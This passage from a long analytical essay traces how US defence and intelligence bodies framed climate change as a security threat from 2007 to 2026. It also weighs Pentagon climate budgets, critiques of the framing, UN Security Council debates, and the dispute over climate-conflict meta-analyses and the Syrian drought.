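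There were probably political reasons as well, though the officers did not state them. Retired officers can campaign for a policy in a way that serving officers cannot. They were also hard to dismiss as environmentalists, and they repeatedly quoted President Bush on climate change and foreign oil to his own Republican administration. In securitization theory's terms, CNA chose speakers whose authority its intended audience already accepted. The request for planning over several decades was closer to riskification.

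### From advice to official language

Congress acted on part of the advice within a year. A defence law passed in January 2008 required the next national security and defence strategies to guide military planners on the effects of climate change. It also required the next Quadrennial Defense Review, the strategy report the Pentagon sends to Congress every four years, to examine whether the armed forces could respond to those effects. These requirements closely matched CNA's first recommendation.

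The intelligence agencies produced their own assessment later in 2008. The text was classified, but Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, presented its conclusions to two House committees in June. The agencies took their climate projections from the United Nations' climate panel and did not try to evaluate the science themselves. They thought climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail before 2030, but would worsen existing problems such as poverty, social tension and weak institutions. This was a more cautious claim than the 2003 scenario, in which alliances collapsed.

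In the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon called climate change "an accelerant of instability or conflict" and repeated that it does not cause conflict alone. It cited an intelligence finding that rising seas already endangered more than thirty American military installations, and promised to assess all its installations. The 2014 review used CNA's phrase, calling the effects of climate change "threat multipliers" that could create conditions for terrorism. Both reviews called for the department to plan for climate change, adapt its bases and use less energy. Neither set a target for national emissions, which the department did not control.

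The first Trump administration removed some of this language, but the rest survived in documents whose authors answered to different people. The president's 2017 National Security Strategy no longer listed climate change as a threat, and the public summary of the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy did not mention it. Yet Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, kept it in the annual threat assessment, the intelligence agencies' public report to Congress. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, quotes the 2019 edition, in which the agencies warned that environmental damage and climate change were likely to "fuel competition for resources, economic distress, and social discontent". That year the White House planned a panel to challenge such analysis, led by William Happer, a physicist on the National Security Council staff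 who rejects mainstream climate science, but the plan failed. Congress also required the Pentagon to report on its bases, and in January 2019 the department found that about two-thirds of the 79 it examined were vulnerable to recurrent flooding.

Official use of the framing reached its height in 2021. A week after taking office, President Biden signed an executive order that made climate change an essential element of foreign policy and national security. It required the intelligence agencies to write a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, and the Pentagon to analyse the risks to its own work. In April Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, went beyond calling climate change a threat multiplier and made a securitizing move in the full sense. He told a summit of world leaders that few threats "truly deserve to be called existential" and that the climate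 crisis did.

The two documents that followed in October were more restrained. In the estimate, which covered the years to 2040, the agencies expected governments to quarrel over who should cut emissions and how fast, and to compete more in a melting Arctic. They expected the worst instability in poor countries, and the eleven that worried them most included Afghanistan, Haiti and Pakistan. They judged that countries would probably miss the goals of the Paris agreement. The estimate contained no requests, because intelligence agencies leave policy to others. In its Climate Risk Analysis, the Pentagon told planners to include climate change in strategies, war games and budgets. NY1's *New climate threats force U.S. to reassess security migration challenges* (2021) treated the analysis as the department's most comprehensive report on the subject.

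That spring the annual threat assessment had warned of migration surges, natural disasters and political instability. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that the intelligence agencies had studied climate change under both parties for decades and that it had become "increasingly accepted" as part of national security (HSToday, *Climate Change Creating 'Mix of Direct and Indirect Threats,' Says Intelligence Assessment*), and the history up to then supported her.

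### Removal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In March the Pentagon cancelled 91 social-science studies on subjects such as migration, climate change and social trends, and said this would save $30 million in a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, wrote online that his department did not do "climate change crap". The official explanation, reproduced in STARRS's *DOD Woke Agenda*, was that research must meet pressing needs for advanced military capabilities. The Pentagon's annual budget was roughly $850 billion, so saving money can hardly have been the main reason.

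Larger cuts soon followed, but nobody has published a clear figure for the climate share. Scientific American reported that Hegseth had announced cuts totalling $800 million, and that possibly up to $100 million of this had funded climate-related work, including a project to decarbonise naval ships and research on how the climate contributes to unrest in Africa. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, described a memo on $580 million of cuts, including more than $360 million in grants, but the memo grouped climate change with diversity programmes, social science and pandemic research.

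Hegseth also ordered the "elimination of 'Climate' distraction" across the Pentagon, but the armed forces were still to prepare for extreme weather, according to the headline of E&E News' *Hegseth*. Engineers could presumably keep raising a sea wall at Norfolk if they described the problem in the paperwork as flooding rather than climate change. If the order works this way in practice, it fits the Paris School's expectation that routines outlast the speeches that first justified them.

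The intelligence agencies also dropped climate change from their annual threat assessment, which Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence, presented to the Senate on 25 March. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) reported that the assessment listed neither climate change nor the environment as a threat, though every such report since at least 2009 had included the subject. Angus King, a senator from Maine, asked Gabbard whether climate change had been solved. She answered that she had focused on the most extreme and direct threats, and that awareness of the environment was "a given" for intelligence officers. When King asked whether she had ordered the omission, she replied, "I don't recall giving that instruction," according to the hearing transcript on Dailymotion. Axios reported this as a denial, which is a little stronger than what she said.

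The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) left little room for climate change because it arranges threats "by actor or perpetrator", first criminals and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A drought has no perpetrator, so it fits poorly into this structure. Wæver and Deudney had argued decades earlier that security thinking looks for hostile intent, and the 2025 document was organized around it. The agencies also limited themselves mainly to threats in the coming year, but that explains less, because the assessments issued under Haines had much the same limit and still covered climate change.

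In the 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) went back to arranging part of its material by subject. AI and quantum computing have their own headings, as do migration, the Arctic, space and cyber attacks. Climate change has none, and the word "climate" does not appear in the text. The pages on migration still contain the threat-multiplier argument, although they don't use that term or name climate change as the cause. The agencies expect extreme weather to keep driving people from their homes indirectly, by damaging the economies and food supplies of poor countries, particularly in Central America.

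The omission is stranger in the Arctic pages, where the agencies describe Russian icebreakers, Chinese plans for a "Polar Silk Road" and increasingly accessible shipping lanes but never mention that the ice is melting. A defence planner could learn from these pages who is moving into the Arctic, but would also want to know why that has become possible and how much further the change may go.

Along with climate change, the 2026 threat assessment omitted foreign interference in American elections. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) found that the agencies had left this subject out for the first time in nearly a decade, and in an election year. Gabbard said that the assessment followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, as IC News' *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment* reported. The assessment's foreword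 cautions against believing that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. That is a reasonable principle for any list of threats, but the agencies gave no analysis to show why climate change, which they had reported as a danger for more than a decade, no longer qualified.

In 2025 Gabbard also gutted the National Intelligence Council office that covered climate and the environment, saying it had pursued a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Sikorsky, a former intelligence officer who directs the Center for Climate and Security, accuses the administration of politicising intelligence and fears that analysts will keep unwelcome warnings to themselves. She is an advocate for the subject, and Biden had his own political reasons for the order that made it a higher priority. But the agencies had also reported on climate change under Coats, when the president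 was hostile to the subject, so it is hard to see their earlier work as mere obedience to Democrats. The loss of the office also poses a problem for the Paris School, because a specialised staff with its own routines lasted only a few months after the leadership changed.

### Allied governments

Other countries had relied on American analysis, and some have begun to publish their own. Sikorsky cites a German intelligence assessment of climate risk, which she dates to 2024, and a British report on nature, biodiversity and security from early 2026. Australia has made a similar assessment but has not released it, so its citizens know that their government considers the subject serious enough to assess, but they know little about what it concluded.

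NATO adopted an action plan on climate change and security in 2021 and called climate change "a defining challenge of our time" in its 2022 Strategic Concept, the document that sets out the alliance's purposes. It has since published yearly assessments of how heat, storms and rising seas affect its forces and installations, and its civilian and military bodies have aimed to cut their own emissions. But the declaration from NATO leaders' 2025 summit in The Hague, a short text mostly about defence spending, did not mention climate change. The alliance decides by consensus, so its language depends partly on what the US government will accept. These examples suggest that the American reversal was one government's decision, but they do not show that allied programmes are safe from a similar one.

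### What became of the 2007 recommendations

Checking each of CNA's five recommendations against the later documents is a stricter test than counting how often the phrase "threat multiplier" appears.

| CNA's recommendation in 2007 | Later official documents |
|---|---|
| Put climate change into security and defence strategies | Congress required it in 2008; the 2010 and 2014 defence reviews included it; the 2018 defence strategy summary left it out; Biden made it central in 2021; the 2025 and 2026 threat assessments omit it |
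| Take a stronger role in stabilising the climate, with long-term emission targets | No target for national emissions in the 2010 or 2014 defence review; part of Biden's 2021 order, which Trump revoked |
| Help poorer countries to cope | Supported in general terms, mostly as cooperation between armed forces |
| Make the armed forces more energy-efficient | Treated with climate change in the 2010 review; Hegseth cut a naval decarbonisation project in 2025 |
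| Assess the danger to military bases | Promised in 2010; a report on 79 bases in 2019; preparation for extreme weather continues under another name |

The Pentagon most readily adopted the proposals that protected its own property and operations. It had the authority to carry them out, and they were useful whatever a president thought of climate science. Emission targets needed action by Congress or the White House, where the support of eleven retired officers was one influence among many.

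The documents also give some evidence that CNA's report mattered. The 2008 law closely resembled its advice and came within nine months, and the Pentagon later used the report's phrase. Goodman and Baudu trace the phrase through American legislation, security policy and foreign governments, although Goodman has an obvious interest in the story. Still, officials might have taken up the subject without CNA. Scientific warnings were becoming stronger in those years, hurricanes had already wrecked bases, and the intelligence agencies knew enough about climate change to brief CNA's board before it wrote the report.

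The retired officers had seen that official language did not necessarily change what happened on the ground. The National Security Strategy at the time already warned that environmental destruction could overwhelm local authorities and even national armed forces. CNA quoted the passage and then complained that, despite this language, there was "insufficient planning and preparation on the operational level".

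## What the security framing of climate change achieved

Budgets are better evidence than strategy documents of whether planning improved after 2007, because a defense department that spends money on sea walls has less to spend on missiles.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon asked Congress for $617 million of what it called climate investment in the 2022 fiscal year, $3.1 billion in 2023 and $5.1 billion in 2024. The first detailed breakdown appeared in the Department of Defense's *Meeting the Climate Challenge* (2022), and the 2024 figure comes from the department's *Enhancing Combat Capability* (2023). Part of the increase may reflect changes in what was counted as climate investment. Conger (2022), in *Unpacking the Pentagon's $3.1 Billion Climate Request*, warned that the categories' contents had changed between 2022 and 2023, which made the totals hard to compare. The 2024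 figure was still only about 0.6 per cent of the $842 billion that the White House's Office of Management and Budget requested for defence that year.

Sorted by purpose, the items in the 2023 request come to the following amounts.

| Purpose | Request for 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply and energy saving at bases | $1,428 million | Local power networks, renewable electricity, efficiency contracts |
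| Research and development | $807 million | Mostly more efficient or electric vehicles, ships and aircraft |
| Protecting bases from the weather, and planning for it | $443 million | Sea walls, erosion control, restored wetlands, base plans |
| Fuel efficiency in military vehicles, ships and aircraft | $237 million | Less drag on transport aircraft, hybrid trucks, electric drive for ships |
| Electric cars for use on bases | $62 million | Leases and charging points |
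| Staff, software and carbon storage | $52 million | Energy managers, forest restoration |
| War games, exercises and disaster planning | $28 million | Tests in which a base cuts off its own power |

Only about a seventh of the money requested was for protecting bases against floods, storms and drought. Nearly half was for their electricity and energy use. The largest item, at $553 million, was mostly for microgrids, local networks that can keep a base running when the public supply fails. Microgrids are as useful after a cyberattack as after a hurricane, and the department justified the programme by citing "all threats, natural and man-made". Nothing in the request was for cutting emissions in the wider economy. That was not the department's job, though its research on batteries and fuels might eventually help civilian industry.

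The department would have spent some of this money even if it had not been labeled climate spending. It asked for $476 million to pay companies that had installed energy-saving equipment on bases and took their fees out of the savings. Conger, who once held a Pentagon post similar to Goodman's, called this "an awkward fit" with climate investment. A year later the department noted that without these projects its energy bills would have been higher by at least as much as the payments. The 2023 list also included $6.3 million for radar amplifiers that draw less power. The 2024 list included $127 million for a water-treatment plant at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, and $70 million to design a maintenance depot for F-35 fighters.

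The totals may also be incomplete. Conger pointed out that they covered very little of the construction budget, although new buildings that meet stricter codes will survive storms better. The department spread the work over many programmes and offices, which makes its actual spending harder to establish. Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* reported that even the $1.6 billion of climate spending that the Trump administration proposed to cut in 2026 was mostly unexplained.

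The department had begun to avoid the word "climate" before Trump returned. Joe Bryan, the defence secretary's climate adviser, and other officials presented the 2023 budget request as national-security planning, according to The Well News' *$3B in DOD Budget to Address Climate Change*. The title of the next year's document put combat capability first. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2025*, the Biden administration promoted energy efficiency and stronger bases "for Warfighting Operations". This was probably sensible politics, but it suggests that by then climate policy needed the armed forces' good name and had less to offer them in return.

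### Emissions and the exemption

The Pentagon's emissions were falling well before it made these requests. In the 2019 fiscal year they were 29.1 per cent below their 2008 level, according to the Department of Defense (2021). The Independent attributes the decline up to 2022 to fewer combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, less training during the Covid pandemic, and better energy efficiency and more renewable power. The first two causes were not climate policy, and the military also had its own reasons to improve efficiency, as the fuel convoys in Iraq had shown.

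In December 2021 President Biden ordered the federal government to use only carbon-free electricity by 2030 and to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The order exempted activities "related to national security, combat, intelligence, or military training", as Nils Gilman, a former climate-security consultant, points out in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Guns of Warming*.

Two totals for the Department of Defense's 2021 emissions give an idea of how much such an exemption can cover. The department reported 51 million tonnes, according to the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, but *Environmental Sustainability* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, gave 18.8 million. The smaller figure matches what the department's *FY 2023 Sustainability Scorecard* counts as "standard operations", mainly electricity and heating for buildings, and leaves out nearly two-thirds of the larger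 total. The difference is mostly fuel for military operations. Jet fuel alone accounts for about half of the department's emissions. An F-35 burns about 1,300 gallons in an hour of flight, which Gilman compares to driving a hybrid car 60,000 miles.

The Department of Defense aimed to cut emissions from standard operations by 65 per cent from the 2008 level by 2030. It had cut them by 30 per cent by 2021, the year of the order, and by 32 per cent by 2023, which left about half the cut to make in seven years. GAO doubted that the department had enough skilled staff to carry out the order, according to Inside Defense's *GAO report environmental sustainability*. In its *Plan to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2023), which Congress had required, the department expected to make progress mainly on bases and to seek improvements in combat systems only where these suited military readiness.

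Gilman calls the exemption "quite a tell", and he is right about the government's own targets, because the Pentagon is by far the largest federal emitter. The exemption matters much less for national emissions. In *Is the US military the world's largest producer of greenhouse gases?*, Rosignol-Cortez (2021) calculated that the armed forces produced just over 1 per cent of American carbon dioxide in 2017, so a Pentagon with no emissions at all would hardly have changed the national total. Sharon Burke, who had run the department's energy programmes, called climate change fundamentally an economic challenge for civilian institutions in an article summarised by the Center for Climate and Security (2014). She did not think cutting emissions was the Pentagon's main contribution. The security framing could reduce emissions substantially only by persuading Congress and the public.

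### Two participants and forty-two interviews

Gilman worked from 2007 to 2013 at Global Business Network, the consultancy that had written the 2003 ice-age scenario. He advised government agencies on how drought might bring down governments in places such as Yemen, and on how rising seas might make bases unusable. He and his colleagues thought the civilian parts of government were failing to deal with climate change, so they hoped to enlist the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which had plenty of money. Gilman likens this to "forum shopping", in which lawyers look for the court most likely to favour their case.

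Their clients accepted the analysis but drew a different conclusion from it. In the Breakthrough Institute essay, Gilman reviews the problems listed in the Pentagon's 2021 Climate Risk Analysis, such as aircraft that carry less in hot air, the evacuation of wounded soldiers and embassy staff, and threats from criminal groups. All of them had been Pentagon priorities long before anyone there worried about the climate. The one new priority he found was a plan to consider the social cost of greenhouse gases in some future decisions. He concludes that climate security "became the basis for demanding more, rather than for acting differently".

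The budget supports part of this, since the department had reason to want microgrids, hybrid trucks and cheaper electricity anyway. But it doesn't support Gilman's further claim that climate served as little more than a justification for enriching the arms industry, because 0.6 per cent of a budget request, some of it for old energy contracts, could not have enriched the industry much.

He is also too generous to the consultants. He writes that their papers always urged a national strategy to cut emissions, but the seven steps in the 2003 report did not include such a strategy. A Pentagon official who took that report to mean the job was to prepare for a harsher climate had read it correctly.

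Gilman makes a similar complaint about the American left. He sees the Green New Deal, a set of proposals for public investment and jobs, as a list of older social-democratic aims under a new name. If he is right, the Pentagon behaved like any other large organisation, and an appeal to the Department of Labor might have produced job-training schemes with "climate" in the title. His account of the Pentagon is then weaker evidence against security framing in particular, but it is still a useful warning to anyone who expects an ally to adopt their aims along with their argument.

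Goodman is pleased with much the same record. In McBrien, Goodman and Patja's *'Threat Multiplier,' Climate, and the Military with Sherri Goodman* (2024), a podcast about her memoir, she argues that criticism from outside is not enough and that an institution has to embrace an idea "in its own terms". She points to the studies that the Pentagon went on to write for itself, which later covered water, energy, food and health. She was therefore trying to achieve something close to what disappoints Gilman. Goodman agrees with the critics that the military is not the answer to global emissions, and thinks diplomacy and development should lead. She says the armed forces can set an example in how they use energy and work on the problem with allies. She concedes that military voices failed to take climate change out of party politics, which some of those involved had hoped they would do.

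Goodman is defending her life's work and Gilman is renouncing part of his, so neither is a neutral witness. *A “precariously unprepared” Pentagon?* (Burnett and Mach, 2021) provides a check on both. It draws on official documents and interviews with forty-two people, some of them climate security researchers and others practitioners from the US military community. Both groups believed climate change was real and dangerous. Most of the researchers also thought the Pentagon treated it as a near-term threat. The practitioners were much less sure, and even those who personally considered it urgent said their colleagues saw it as a low priority for the future. According to Ratner's *Political Climate*, practitioners rated the importance of climate in their work at 3.67 out of 10, and researchers rated it at 7.05.

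People who study climate security will naturally rate it highly, so comparing the two scores is not quite fair. The disagreement about the Pentagon's priorities is more informative. The outside experts seem to have trusted public statements that insiders did not take very seriously. Burnett and Mach found that planners used evidence about climate threats only selectively, which fits Gilman's account better than Goodman's. But their interviews took place before the larger budgets of 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show whether those budgets changed anyone's mind.

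### Why climate change had no war on terror

Gilman and Goodman both describe changes inside one department. Full securitization would also have brought extraordinary measures. McDonald (2024) asks in *Emergency measures?* why these never came, comparing how the United States, Britain and Australia treated climate change and terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

All three governments presented terrorism as an overriding threat. Nearly 90 per cent of Americans supported military action in Afghanistan in October 2001, and Congress voted by large majorities for the wars there and in Iraq. Governments expanded surveillance and police powers, tightened borders and restricted civil liberties, and the United States created a Department of Homeland Security. By contrast, climate change received a passing mention in the American security strategy of 2002 and none in the British and Australian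 defence papers of 2003. Nobody in power proposed equally drastic measures on climate change. McDonald suggests these might have included an international ban on mining or trading fossil fuels, sanctions or even military action against heavy emitters, or a new body with the power to enforce national commitments.

Terrorism and climate change were both uncertain threats, so uncertainty does not explain the difference. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for responding to even a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. The same rule would have justified almost any cut in emissions.

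McDonald considers several other explanations. A terrorist attack is sudden and has a perpetrator, while the harm from warming is gradual, and scientists could seldom confidently attribute a particular flood or fire to it. The US government believed it could fight terrorists with the tools it had, but no country can stop climate change alone. McDonald also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thought Americans expected quick benefits at an acceptable price from action against terrorism but not from action on climate. McDonald gives most weight to ideology. President Bush and the Australian prime minister, John Howard, treated emission cuts as an intolerable economic burden but then paid for long and costly wars.

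His comparison works best as a description of those years. It cannot show that security framing failed then, because the leaders he studied had not yet tried it on climate change. A better test came after 2021, when the American defence secretary called the climate crisis existential and President Biden plainly wanted to act. McDonald finds no exceptional measures in that period either. The closest was probably Biden's 2022 use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to support American makers of solar parts and heat pumps. If leaders' beliefs had been the main obstacle, a change of leader should have made more difference. The need for other countries to act and voters' reluctance to pay seem at least as important.

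Climate campaigners may not want the kind of political response that terrorism received. The war on terror led to secret CIA prisons, and its restrictions on civil liberties fell disproportionately on Muslims. Many of the powers and institutions it created remain in place more than twenty years later. This record supports the Copenhagen School's fears about what successful securitization does to ordinary politics and counts against Deudney's expectation that a sense of crisis will soon fade.

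### The Security Council

Advocates also took the argument to the United Nations Security Council, the one international body that can order all states to act against a threat to peace. When Britain chaired the Council in April 2007, it used the position to hold the Council's first debate on climate change. Goodman recalls that the British foreign secretary borrowed the framing of CNA's new report.

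Many governments objected to discussing climate change in the Security Council. The Council has fifteen members, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution. Nearly every state takes part in the UN's climate negotiations, which work by consensus and recognise that rich countries should carry more of the burden. Pakistan, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77, told the Council that it was encroaching on the work of bodies in which all UN members have a voice. China argued that the Council lacked the expertise and was the wrong place for decisions that needed wide participation. The Pacific island states disagreed. Papua New Guinea said on their behalf that the dangers they faced were no less serious than those faced by nations threatened by guns and bombs.

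The meeting produced no decision. Four years later, under Germany's presidency, the Council agreed on a statement making the threat-multiplier argument that climate change might in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace. In 2017 it began to mention climate in resolutions on particular conflicts, starting with the Lake Chad region in Africa.

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger tried to make this work systematic. Their draft resolution asked the UN secretary-general to report on the security effects of climate change and to take them into account in preventing conflicts. It imposed no emission cuts. More than a hundred governments sponsored it and twelve Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained. Russia argued that the draft would distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India said the draft would move the subject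 out of the climate negotiations, where developing countries have a say and rich countries still owed money they had promised.

The fear that the Council would take over climate policy did not come true. Governments negotiated the 2015 Paris agreement in the ordinary climate talks, while the Council was still arguing about whether climate change was its business. The objections to Council involvement may have prevented a takeover, but they were also convenient for Russia, a large exporter of oil and gas. Fourteen years of advocacy produced a number of debates, a cautious statement and some paragraphs in resolutions. Most of the world's governments endorsed the 2021 draft resolution, but it could not pass unless each of the Council's five permanent members agreed or abstained.

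### What would have happened anyway

Much of the Pentagon's climate work began before anyone used the phrase "threat multiplier". *The US military's fatal stance on climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon had paid for research on greenhouse gases since the mid-1950s and that the Navy was raising piers against flooding as early as the 1990s. Engineers do not need a security argument to raise a flooded pier. Burnett and Mach likewise found that awareness inside the department increased after climate-related damage. Sea walls and more efficient engines would therefore probably have come without the framing, though perhaps later and with less planning.

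Goodman's own stories include changes that did not depend on threat language. In the 1980s an Air Force officer, Tom Morehouse, learned from an Environmental Protection Agency official that the Air Force's firefighting chemicals were damaging the ozone layer. The two men worked together on replacements, and Morehouse attended some of the negotiations for the 1987 ozone treaty. In the early 1990s the Army was cutting down trees at Fort Bragg where a protected woodpecker nested. After an official ruling went against it, the Army kept the trees and used them as obstacles in training. Environmental law and a technical conversation were enough in these cases, perhaps because each problem had a specific remedy that did not cost the armed forces much.

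The best case for the framing comes from Congress. In 2007 John Warner, a Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a Democrat, sponsored the amendment that put CNA's first recommendation into law. The more striking example is from 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump rejected climate policy. That year's defence act required each armed service to name the ten bases most vulnerable to climate change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change and Adaptation*. The same Congress would probably not have asked a civilian department for such a list. For the 2020 fiscal year Congress added a requirement that bases include climate risks in their plans, although Conger found in 2022 that the Department of Defense had moved very slowly.

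The support was limited to protection. Congress continued to strengthen bases, but by the end of 2024 it had given what the Center for Climate and Security (2025) called a "fairly conclusive signal" that it did not want to deal with the emissions of defence contractors. The Pentagon's climate requests probably grew after 2021 more because Biden gave climate orders to the whole government than because of the security argument. The argument had more effect on what officials put in the requests and how they defended them.

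No sizeable cut in national emissions can be traced to the framing, and other countries did more without relying on it. In *Security in Climate Change Discourse*, Hayes and Knox-Hayes (2014) found that security arguments were important in building support for climate policy in the United States, while European leaders talked mainly about leadership and opportunity. Europe's policy was more ambitious. But the Americans may have turned to security language because other arguments had already failed in Congress, so the comparison does not prove that this language held them back.

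When Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, its sponsors promoted it mainly by promising lower energy bills and factory jobs. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, fifteen years after the retired officers appealed to a Republican administration. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of the law's clean energy subsidies.

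## Whether the claimed threats are real: conflict research and AI testing

Neither the Pentagon's climate budgets nor the speed with which Hegseth cut them shows whether climate change is dangerous. Storms have already wrecked military bases, so some claims about the danger hardly need testing. Whether climate change leads to more fighting is much harder to check. Evidence on the dangers of AI is newer, and most of it comes from tests or accidents during tests.

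### Heat, rain and violence

The best-known attempt to measure the link is by Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*. They combined 60 studies of violence of many kinds, from assaults to civil wars, and left out any study that simply compared hot countries with cool ones. Nigeria and Norway differ in climate, but they also differ in history, wealth and politics, and no researcher can measure all the differences. The studies they kept compare each place with itself at different times, using versions of this equation:

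$$\text{conflict}_{it} = \beta \times \text{climate}_{it} + \mu_i + \theta_t + \epsilon_{it}$$

*i* is a place and *t* is a period, such as a year. The term μ captures permanent differences between places, and θ captures changes over time, such as economic growth, that might affect both climate and conflict data. The last term is the variation in conflict that the equation doesn't explain. The main quantity of interest, β, is the change in conflict associated with a given change in climate. Political conditions don't affect whether a particular summer is hot, so β is more likely to reflect an effect of the weather than a coincidence.

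Hsiang and his co-authors measured changes in climate in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the weather in each place normally varies. Giving more weight to the more precise studies, they found that a shift of one standard deviation towards warmer weather or more extreme rainfall was associated with 2.3 per cent more violence between individuals and 11.1 per cent more conflict between groups. The median estimates were higher, at about 4 and 14 per cent.

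These are percentages of the existing risk. If a country had a 5 per cent chance of civil war in a normal year, an 11.1 per cent increase would raise it to about 5.6 per cent. That is a small change for one country in one year, but most inhabited places were on course to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Hsiang and colleagues did not claim that climate was the main cause of conflict, and they could not establish how it contributed. Bad harvests might make fighting more attractive than farming, but lost farm income cannot be the whole explanation. One study they reviewed found that riots in India followed poor rains even in districts where dams irrigated the fields.

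Twenty-six researchers disputed the result in *One effect to rule them all* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014). The US Army helped fund their work, so Pentagon money also supported research that questioned the threat. The researchers argued that many of the studies covered the same African countries in the same decades and so were not independent evidence. They also objected to averaging urban riots with civil wars, and heatwaves with floods. Finally, they said the original analysis took one climate measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect, and omitted several later papers that had reached different conclusions about rainfall and civil war.

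They then repeated the calculation for civil conflict alone, using all the main climate measures and the previous period's weather instead of the current period's. The median effect fell to 3.5 per cent, and the range around it included both large negative and large positive effects.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014). They accused the critics of coding errors and of a basic statistical mistake, which was to confuse the spread of results between studies with the uncertainty about the average. If a hundred people are aged from 1 to 100, their average age is about 50, and the wide range of ages does not mean that the average might be 4. The three researchers corrected what they regarded as errors, kept the critics' choice of studies, and still found a statistically significant effect.

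| Calculation | Weather used | Increase in conflict per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues (2013), all conflict between groups | Mostly the same period | 11.1% |
| Buhaug and colleagues (2014), civil conflict | Previous period | 3.5% |
| Hsiang and colleagues' correction of that figure | Previous period | 3.9% |
| Hsiang and colleagues, critics' version with current weather | Same period | 10.0% |
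| Hsiang and colleagues, critics' choice of studies | Both periods added together | 4.1% |

The two sides' averages are closer than their language suggests, differing by less than half a percentage point when they use the same studies and timing. The larger gap, between about 4 and about 10 per cent, comes from the choice of timing, and there is no agreed theory of how quickly bad weather should lead to war. Hsiang and his co-authors seem right that the average effect is above zero. But a defence planner usually wants to know about a particular country, and for that the spread matters more than the average. In the original analysis, the effects on conflict between groups ranged from a 5 per cent decrease to a 32 per cent increase, even without the most extreme tenth.

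### What eleven experts could agree on

Five years later, some of the opponents took part in a joint assessment. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) questioned eleven leading researchers for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. The group included Burke and Buhaug, who were among the most vociferous in the earlier disputes, according to panel members writing in New Security Beat. The assessment covered only organised armed conflict within countries, which avoided the problem of averaging personal violence, such as bar fights, with civil wars.

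The experts' best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. All of them thought 10 per cent was possible. They agreed that other causes mattered much more, and ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as particularly influential. Climate came low on their list of sixteen causes, and they were less certain about its influence than about any of the others.

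The experts expected the danger to grow. On average, they thought that climate had substantially increased the risk in about 5 per cent of conflicts so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase at 13 per cent if the world warmed by about 2°C above its pre-industrial temperature, and at 26 per cent for about 4°C. Individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. The experts had to imagine today's societies in a much hotter world, since nobody knows how rich or well governed societies will be by then.

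These are informed judgements, not measurements, but they are probably the fairest short statement of what the field believed in 2019. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, objected that the assessment was ambiguous about whether it attributed conflict to climate or to climate change. A drought that would have happened without greenhouse gas emissions still counts as climate. The range of 3 to 20 per cent therefore does not estimate how much conflict human-caused warming has produced, and an official who cites it that way claims more than the experts did.

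### Drought and war in Syria

Politicians more often cited a single war than an average across many conflicts. President Obama said that climate-related drought had "helped fuel the early unrest in Syria", and CNA's retired officers used the same example in a 2014 report. The main scientific support came from *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (2015), in which Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues calculated that human influence had made a three-year drought as severe as Syria's two to three times more likely. They argued that the drought ruined harvests and drove farming families into the cities, adding to the pressures behind the 2011 uprising.

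Selby, Dahi and colleagues examined all three claims in this chain in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017). They accepted that north-eastern Syria had suffered a severe drought. In the winter of 2007–08 the city of Deir ez-Zor received only 12 per cent of its usual rain. But most of western Syria, including Damascus and Aleppo, had more rain than average, and Dara'a, where by most accounts the war began, had roughly its normal amount. They also doubted the link to human emissions, because the rainfall records showed one unusually dry decade rather than a steady decline over the century.

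The second claim depended on a figure of 1.5 million people displaced by drought. Selby and colleagues traced it to a short humanitarian news report that quoted one Syrian official, and suspected he had meant the number of people affected, not displaced. The United Nations, using Syrian government figures, estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had moved. Some of them would have moved anyway, since people had been leaving the region for years. The government also ended fuel subsidies in May 2008, which more than quadrupled the price overnight, and ended fertiliser subsidies a year later. Farmers who pumped groundwater onto their wheat may have suffered more from the price of fuel than from the lack of rain.

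The last claim, that these migrants contributed to the uprising, had the weakest evidence. The studies that made it relied on journalism and policy papers. Syria had also taken in about 1.5 million Iraqi refugees, and its own population had grown by about 3 million in the years before the war, so families from the north-east were a small part of the pressure on its cities.

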